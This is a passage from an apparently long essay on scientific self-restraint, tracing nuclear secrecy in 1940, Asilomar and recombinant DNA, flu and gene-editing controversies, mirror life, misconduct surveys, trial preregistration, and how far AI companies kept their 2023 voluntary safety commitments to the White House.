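The most valuable secret may have been Anderson and Fermi's measurement showing that carbon could slow neutrons without absorbing many of them, which a reactor needs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing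 the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know that, but the German error shows that a secret can be worth keeping even when rivals understand the general idea.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, unintentionally leaked the first step in a process that leads from ordinary uranium to plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They published it without seeing the connection with fission. Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the whole process, though he too had not realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb. Good will would not have prevented this leak, because the researchers did not recognise the danger in their own results.

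Protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the system for withholding papers that Szilard could not. As chairman of a subcommittee of the National Research Council, Breit asked journal editors to send him possibly sensitive papers before publication. His subcommittee read them, released the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed on fission. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation.

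Breit's scheme resembled the one that had failed in 1939, but by the time Breit proposed his, France was falling to the German army and the physicists felt the danger themselves. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit's scheme also required less trust, because he did not have to win over a competitor in Paris and could work through the few editors who handled nearly every important American physics paper, rather than rely on each author's restraint.

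Scientists who suddenly stop publishing on a well-known subject can alert their rivals to its importance. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the Physical Review, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect, and pressed Moscow harder. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 after finding nothing about fission in recent American, British or German journals. A veteran of the Soviet project thought the letter may have played some role in Stalin's decision to start building a bomb, but said the cause was still unclear.

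### The scientists who stayed

The physicists who withheld their papers continued their research. Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in the bomb, because he and many others feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear to at least some of them that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, then asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat's doubts had begun that March, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

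Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these scientists to have a social conscience, but thought they were a minority. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

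This is one man's impression, written forty years later, but it fits what Oppenheimer said about "technically sweet" problems. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, also cited inertia, since people who had come so far were eager to see the result. This is relevant to any plan to join a dangerous project for a limited purpose and leave once that purpose is gone. Many of the scientists had such a purpose, but only one is known to have left when it disappeared.

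Rotblat's departure also had little chance of influencing anyone. When he asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. When he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

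Other scientists inside the project also objected. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that America could keep its lead for only a few years and that an arms race would follow unless nations agreed on controls. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement much harder to reach, because few countries would trust a nation that had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

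The committee also no longer trusted unsupported promises. "No paper agreement can be sufficient," it wrote, because no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. It suggested stationing international agents at uranium mines to ration the ore, or having inspectors account for every pound of uranium after it was mined. Szilard signed this demand for verification six years after asking his colleagues only to promise not to publish.

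The report changed nothing. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the Secretary was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the text. Other scientists also disagreed with it. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton sat on a panel that advised the government on the same question. In the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. The government's advisory committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The scientists were divided, so the officials who made the decision could choose whose advice to follow.

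### Recombinant DNA

Biologists went further than the physicists by stopping experiments. In the early 1970s two American laboratories learned to cut DNA from different species, join the pieces and put them into living cells, which passed the new genes on to their descendants. This technique, recombinant DNA, promised new medicines. But a researcher at an ordinary bench in a city laboratory might also use it to give a dangerous bacterium resistance to antibiotics, or to put a cancer gene into a bacterium that normally lives harmlessly in people.

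In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of experiment until scientists could meet to discuss them. Researchers largely complied. The request was narrow and temporary, and it came from people who were giving up their own experiments. The National Academy of Sciences had also asked Berg's group to advise the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, so anyone tempted to ignore the letter had to consider how the NIH might respond.

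About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Nearly all were life scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, remembered scientists queuing for the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard about. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron also recalled the lawyers telling the scientists that if they were not careful, people who knew less about the field and cared less about it would step in.

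The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more hazardous. Some safeguards were physical, ranging from ordinary good practice on an open bench to sealed rooms with filtered air. Others were biological, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to postpone a few kinds of experiment because no available safeguard seemed good enough. Matching the safeguards to the risk made the rules easier to accept, since researchers with low-risk projects lost very little.

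In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. On the evening of the announcement, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. He said, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." The city set up a review board and threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, and scientists had to explain their plans to people outside their field. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

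Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance may not have caused this, since the city already had Harvard and MIT, but it did not drive the industry away. The ordinance also covered companies that took no federal money. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its guidelines, but it could not penalise those companies in the same way.

### Who broke the rules, and who noticed

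Three breaches became well known, all at University of California campuses. In early 1977, a San Francisco team was racing to clone the rat insulin gene. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the NIH had certified it as safe. The researchers said they destroyed the material when they learned of the mistake and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The journal Science reported the breach that September, and the laboratory's leaders had to explain themselves at a Senate hearing.

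In 1980 a university biosafety committee in San Diego investigated Samuel Kennedy, a virologist there, for cloning a virus that the guidelines did not yet allow. Kennedy resigned. The same year Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, treated two patients with a severe inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy, by putting recombinant DNA into their bone marrow cells. Cline did not have approval from his own university's ethics committee. The Los Angeles Times exposed the experiment that October. Cline resigned as head of his division, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

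Mutual criticism among scientists, on which Merton and Polanyi relied, was poorly suited to finding such breaches. Merton expected experts to catch cheats by testing published results. But the insulin result was correct, and repeating it would not have revealed which plasmid the team had used first. To find unsafe work, someone has to inspect the laboratory or hear from a person who was there.

The penalties also came from outside the profession's informal culture. Kennedy answered to an employer, and Cline lost funding that the NIH controlled. None of the three breaches caused a known outbreak, so they are weak evidence that the research was as dangerous as Berg's group had feared. The penalties do show that the guidelines had some force, but three famous cases are not enough to estimate how many breaches went unnoticed.

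### Three readings of Asilomar

Fifty years later, scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. The historian Luis Campos, one of the meeting's organisers, told them that people remember the original conference in three competing ways. Some see it as a model of responsible self-governance, some as a needless disruption that harmed science, and some as an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

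The case for the first reading is that scientists warned of the dangers of their own work before anyone had been hurt, and accepted delays and costs. Their system of graded containment still shapes laboratory safety. Berg's group had good reason to postpone experiments whose dangers nobody could yet estimate.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. In 1974 nobody knew that the danger from recombinant DNA was small, and researchers learned this partly by doing the experiments behind the barriers that Asilomar had recommended. Their experience was reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978. Critics who think the alarm was needless point out that the feared epidemics never came. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but later became one of the sharpest critics of the whole affair. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*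 (2025), a magazine article about Berg, opens with his reluctance to say whether he regretted speaking out.

The suspicion that scientists were protecting themselves has solid support. Green, McNealy and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, argue that calls for public participation in genetic engineering frightened the organisers. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and presented what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes a participant who called the guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Capron's memory of the lawyers' warning also supports this suspicion.

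Safeguards adopted out of self-interest can still work. A sealed laboratory protects a biologist from leaks equally well whether the motive is conscience or keeping Congress from intervening. The motive matters more for what the scientists left out. They addressed accidents in their own laboratories, which they could fix without giving up the research, but not deliberate misuse, even though the Soviet Union was then building up a secret biological weapons programme. Researchers who decide which risks to address are likely to choose those they can solve without stopping their work.

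J. Benjamin Hurlbut objects to the precedent more than to the rules. In a 2025 essay in Science, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that such self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has eventually "engendered reactive distrust". The essay in Issues in Science and Technology is less critical of Berg and his colleagues, but treats Asilomar as a small part of a longer negotiation that also involved the NIH, city councils and residents. The record supports this view. The scientists paused the research and drafted the first guidelines, roughly the role Chehadé would give scientists in AI, but the guidelines had force because a funder and some city governments adopted them.

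### Bird flu

Influenza researchers stopped only after they had done the experiments that alarmed people. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should look for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers to recreate the viruses.

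That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. It lasted about a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. The board dropped its objection to publication after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full during the pause.

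The researchers had therefore made a real but limited concession. They had agreed not to repeat or extend a result they had already obtained and were about to publish, and they decided themselves when the pause would end. They ended it in January 2013, saying it had given governments time to review their policies, although researchers who depended on American funding had to wait for new rules.

The next pause came from the US government, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House halted new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza or the viruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked researchers with existing funding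 to stop voluntarily. The halt ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for projects likely to create a potential pandemic virus.

Officials published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. In May 2025, just before that date, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Scientists had started the first pause, but within a few years the government that funded the experiments was making most of the decisions about which ones could go ahead.

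### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The embryos were healthy, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. The editing could also have caused unintended genetic changes that the girls might pass on to their descendants.

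Scientists had a clear norm against creating gene-edited babies. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and some respected scientists abroad knew something of his plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had learned of it from He months earlier, scolded him and urged him to stop. Stephen Quake, He's former adviser at Stanford, had told him to obtain proper ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned by email that a woman was pregnant, objected, and asked not to be kept informed.

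None of these scientists raised a public alarm. They had expressed disapproval in private, as one would expect from Merton's account of science, so calling them indifferent would be too simple. But private disapproval works on people who fear losing their colleagues' respect, and He Jiankui seems to have expected fame. The scientists also had no obvious authority to call, since he worked in another country, and they could not easily tell whether he had a firm plan or was just talking. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential way to report unethical or unsafe gene editing.

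A journalist at MIT Technology Review broke the story after finding the clinical trial's registration documents. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two of his collaborators. China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo. Many laboratories that could have done the same experiment had held back because of the profession's consensus, but one person ignoring it was enough for the experiment to happen, and the children were born before any penalty could apply.

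### Mirror life

In December 2024 scientists gave a much earlier warning, about bacteria that nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules of life have left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect one either. If a mirror bacterium escaped and found enough to eat, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

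Thirty-eight scientists described this danger in Science and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support the work. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, Adamala told a reporter that researchers still had to meet about risks they could foresee. Participants at a conference in Paris that June discussed which research should be off limits.

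The earlier cases suggest that this restraint has a fair chance of lasting. Scientists have kept to limits most reliably when a few people controlled the means to go further, as Breit's editors did in 1940 and the NIH did in 1976. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that the gene splicers of 1975 could keep things "under control" because they were a very small group. Likewise, only a handful of laboratories have the skills to work towards a mirror cell, and they depend on grants.

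Researchers who renounce mirror bacteria also give up little, because the project is distant and speculative. Joliot, by contrast, feared losing credit and money, and He Jiankui wanted to be first. Researchers can still study single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. This exception makes the limit easier to accept but weakens it over time. Better methods for making large mirror molecules would bring a mirror cell closer, so scientists may eventually have to stop work that has become valuable to them.

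Outside pressure has so far been weaker for mirror life than in the other cases. War made American physicists accept censorship, and the scientists at Asilomar faced the threat of legislation. Restraint on mirror life has depended mainly on scientific argument and the cooperation of funders. That may be enough while nobody can make mirror cells, but it would do little to stop a wealthy laboratory or a government that decided to make them in secret.

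Frontier AI developers would find most of these conditions harder to meet. They already have the capability and paying customers, and they would lose far more by stopping than a university biologist did in 1974. They share one advantage with the physicists of 1940, which is that only a few groups do the most advanced work. But Breit's editors had no stake in publishing the papers they held back, whereas AI companies decide whether to release their own products.

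## How often do scientists break their own norms, and does checking change what they report?

The cases of He Jiankui and the insulin team are known because someone exposed them, so they cannot show how often scientists break the rules. Official counts also miss undetected cases. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, cites two estimates based on cases the US government had confirmed, which put fraud at one scientist in 100,000 or one in 10,000. Between 1977 and 1990, however, the US Food and Drug Administration routinely audited the data behind clinical studies and found serious misconduct by 2% of clinical investigators, a rate at least 200 times as high as either estimate. Clinical investigators may differ from other scientists, but much of the gap probably comes from how thoroughly their work was checked.

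### What researchers admit

Surveys avoid this problem by asking scientists directly. Fanelli pooled surveys that asked about inventing or distorting data, leaving out plagiarism. Across seven of them, an average of 1.97% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Across twelve, 14.12% said they knew of a colleague who had (9.91% to 19.72%). Many more admitted to questionable research practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling, with up to 33.7% doing so in one survey.

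A later Dutch survey found higher rates. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, invited academics in every field at 22 universities and medical centres, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. An estimated 8.3% (6.2% to 10.3%) had fabricated or falsified research in the previous three years. About half (51.3%) frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, scoring it at least 5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The most common were not submitting sound studies with negative results (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%). The 51.3% also covers practices that aren't necessarily dishonest, such as poor supervision and inadequate notes.

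For the two most serious questions, the Dutch team used randomised response, which protects people who confess. In a simple version, each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession. Suppose 540 out of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them got heads, so the other 40 come from the roughly 500 people who got tails, and about 8% are guilty. The coin tosses add noise, so the estimates are less precise than those from direct questions.

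Most of these researchers don't reject the norms they break. In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) surveyed 3,247 NIH-funded early- and mid-career scientists and compared the ideals they endorsed with how they described their own and their colleagues' behaviour. The gap was especially wide for colleagues, who respondents thought typically followed the opposite of Merton's norms more than the norms themselves. Competitive fields looked worse than cooperative ones. The Dutch respondents showed a similar pattern, scoring 6.1 out of 7 for their own support of scientific norms and 4.2 for how well their peers followed them.

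Economists were just as inconsistent in a survey by Necker (2014). At least 60% rejected each questionable practice, but 94% said they had engaged in at least one practice the profession does not accept. Fewer than 4% admitted to fabrication or plagiarism.

### Why the answers may be wrong

A scientist who has invented data has good reason to lie about it in a survey or not to respond. The response rate in the Dutch survey was about 21% at the institutions where the team could calculate it, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fanelli found that scientists were more likely to admit that they had "modified" results to improve the outcome than that they had reported something they knew was untrue, so some of them evidently did not regard the improved data as false.

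Researchers also judge their own conduct generously. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. According to Neuroscience News, 55% said they were as good as most, 44% said they were better and 1% said they were worse. Tinghög called this "a statistical impossibility", which is slightly too strong, because a few researchers with very poor practice could pull the average below nearly everyone else's level. But that explanation is unlikely if questionable practices are as common in Sweden as in the Netherlands.

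Reports about colleagues can overstate misconduct, because several people may describe the same incident. One survey in Fanelli's review avoided this by asking only one researcher per department, and found that a lower share, 5.2%, had seen fabrication or falsification. Even in that survey, 24% of the reported cases did not meet the US government's definition of misconduct. Randomised response can also overstate misconduct, because people who misread the instructions and wrongly answer yes inflate the estimate.

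The true rate of serious misconduct is uncertain, but it is probably a few per cent, and perhaps as high as one researcher in twelve over three years. That is more than Merton's "very rare". A large majority of researchers still do not invent or falsify anything, though smaller distortions are common.

In the Dutch survey, respondents who rated reviewers as one standard deviation more likely to detect bad practice had nearly 40% lower odds of fabrication or falsification. Stronger support for scientific norms was associated with odds about a fifth lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The survey does not prove that fear of detection keeps scientists honest, because people who have cheated successfully may have learned how little reviewers notice. The perceived chance of detection also had no measurable association with frequent questionable practices, perhaps because researchers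 do not think of these as something to hide.

### Naming the outcome in advance

A check can reduce that kind of distortion only if it works on people who believe they are being honest. Trial registration does this by making researchers commit to a plan before they know the results.

A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but researchers are still tempted to emphasize whichever outcome looks significant. A researcher who sees fewer strokes in the treated group may sincerely decide that strokes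 were always the most important outcome.

Registration removes that choice. Researchers enter the trial's design and main ("primary") outcome in a public database before publishing, and ideally before starting, so anyone can later compare the paper with the entry. A 1997 law created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and in the following years many leading medical journals began to require registration for publication.

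Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

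In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If they had been free to choose the measure after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have looked like successes.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Their comparison is observational, and because every team registered after 2000 and none did before, anything else that changed around then could have caused it. They found little support for some alternatives. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, and nearly all trials of this size are published, so journals' preference for positive results cannot explain much. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running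 the trials.

The kind of outcome changed too. Roughly half of the earlier trials measured bodily markers such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to shift than the risk of death. All but four of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. This change explains only part of the decline, because even among trials that counted such events, about 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. Trial size may also matter. Of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

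### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Psychologists have gone a step further with registered reports. Authors send a journal their question and method before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the authors carry out the plan. This restrains editors as well as authors, since editors also prefer positive results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

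Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports then published in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, so these papers may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Some researchers use the format to repeat an earlier experiment that they doubt. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications in the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, the share of positive results in registered reports rose only to 50%. Researchers might also save the format for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be true, or those who choose it might be unusually careful. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard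 Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers. He again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but concluded that it was still unclear whether the format caused the difference.

Poor-quality research is a less likely explanation for the failures. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous, and no worse on any of 19 criteria.

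Filing a plan in advance may not by itself reduce the share of positive results. In ordinary preregistration, psychologists post their hypotheses and methods online, but the journal doesn't promise to publish the study. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the first group and 68% in the second, although the researchers had expected preregistration to lower it. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many people they needed.

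These percentages are not directly comparable with Scheel's, because van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per study instead of only the first hypothesis, and the researchers they studied had chosen to preregister. Still, the contrast fits the idea that a commitment works best when somebody else has to act on it. With a registered report, reviewers examine the plan before the study begins and the journal has already agreed not to reject the paper for a disappointing result, whereas with an ordinary preregistration, a reviewer may never read the plan.

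### Rules that journals adopt quickly and authors ignore

A norm may achieve little when nobody can check whether people follow it, as with the rules on AI in scientific writing. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, report that every major publisher told authors to disclose their use of AI within months of ChatGPT's release, faster than academic publishing had ever adapted its rules. Three years later, only 1% to 2% of papers in the fields measured disclosed AI use.

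Nobody knows how many authors break the disclosure rule, because estimates of undisclosed AI use vary widely. But Castellacci and colleagues describe AI use as widespread, and authors have a clear reason not to disclose it. In one study, readers who learned that an author had used AI rated the manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Only the author who discloses bears that penalty, though everyone benefits from knowing how researchers use AI. Many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI at all, so a reviewer who has used it cannot disclose this without admitting to a violation.

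Researchers are formally required to disclose AI use, just as they are required to register trials. An editor can look up a registration in seconds and refuse a paper that lacks one, but has no reliable way to tell whether a language model wrote a paragraph. Some traces of careless AI use are easier to find. Auditors can detect invented references, for example, by checking whether each reference exists, without relying on authors to admit anything. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, found an invented reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

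Rules on disclosing financial ties had more effect on the heart trials. Before 2000, only 1 of the 30 papers mentioned researchers' ties to industry. After medical journals began asking for disclosure, 28% of the papers still had no disclosure section, but every paper that had one listed at least one author who had consulted for industry. In *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, Jamieson and McNutt give journals much of the credit for strengthening transparency by making disclosure, preregistration and access to data conditions of publication.

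Registration also suggests that requiring a practice can change researchers' norms. Researchers at first resented registration as a sign of distrust, but over about a decade they came to see it as a mark of good work. Castellacci and colleagues attribute this change largely to leading journals requiring registration and displaying it. Many researchers would also welcome firmer rules on AI. In a survey of 6,215 researchers that Castellacci and colleagues cite, 85% wanted guidance from regulators.

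### Misreporting a result and endangering the public

None of these figures measures how often scientists put other people at risk. Most scientists neither falsify their results nor endanger the public, and those who do one do not necessarily do the other. The insulin team broke a safety rule but published a correct result, and a psychologist who leaves out an inconvenient experiment may mislead colleagues without endangering anyone. The surveys also covered mostly academics and medical researchers, so their percentages are weak evidence of how many employees of an AI company would hide a hazard.

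The two failings coincide when the result is evidence about safety. A developer who runs many tests on a model and then decides which to feature in the public report has much the same freedom heart researchers had before 2000. The report can be too reassuring even if the staff don't intend to deceive anyone. They could give up that freedom by naming the tests and the failing scores in advance. As with preregistration in psychology, this would probably achieve little unless someone outside the team compared the final report with the plan.

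## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1974 call for a pause in gene splicing, wrote in 2008 that most scientists in the field at the time of the call worked in public institutions, so they could get together and voice their opinions. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* cites this remark and contrasts that situation with AI, where most scientists work for private companies. Berg also wrote that economic self-interest complicates many issues in science and technology.

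### What a company has to lose

A biologist who stopped an experiment in 1974 might lose a discovery to a rival but kept the same university salary, whereas an AI company that stops training may lose customers, investors and staff to competitors. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a researcher whose warning delays a release may lose money. Companies also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, and this secrecy can hide a safety failure.

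Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley saw these pressures as members of OpenAI's board. OpenAI had tried to guard against such pressures by giving control to a non-profit board that had a duty to humanity rather than to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate.

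Toner and McCauley were parties to the dispute, and OpenAI's new board rejected their account. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it was not caused by concerns about product safety. But Toner and McCauley's argument doesn't depend on who was right about Altman, because OpenAI had an unusually strong safeguard on paper and the board still could not uphold its decision to dismiss him. Most of the staff sided with the chief executive, which also counts against expecting researchers to restrain their employers.

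The companies reply that competition can promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes trying to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. If customers prefer the more careful company, its rivals have to become more careful too. Anthropic's growth is some evidence that caution need not ruin a business.

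But customers can reward only the precautions they can see, and they care most about dangers to themselves. A firm that buys a coding assistant will pay for one that doesn't leak its files. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone, including other companies' customers. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom, and now wants companies to coordinate on slowing down, with help from governments.

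### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to protect unreleased model weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish safety evaluations. The government attached no penalties and created no system for monitoring compliance.

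Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two researchers separately judged every company on every criterion, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had met the criterion.

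The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
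|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Cover all the listed risks in red-teaming | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did best on promises that also served their business. All of them described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, did not. This criterion is one of the most important on the list for judging whether researchers are free to act on what they know.

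Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images (92%), but many got full marks because they had no models that produced either. The eight that had such models averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (17%), with eleven getting zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), which is harder to excuse because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

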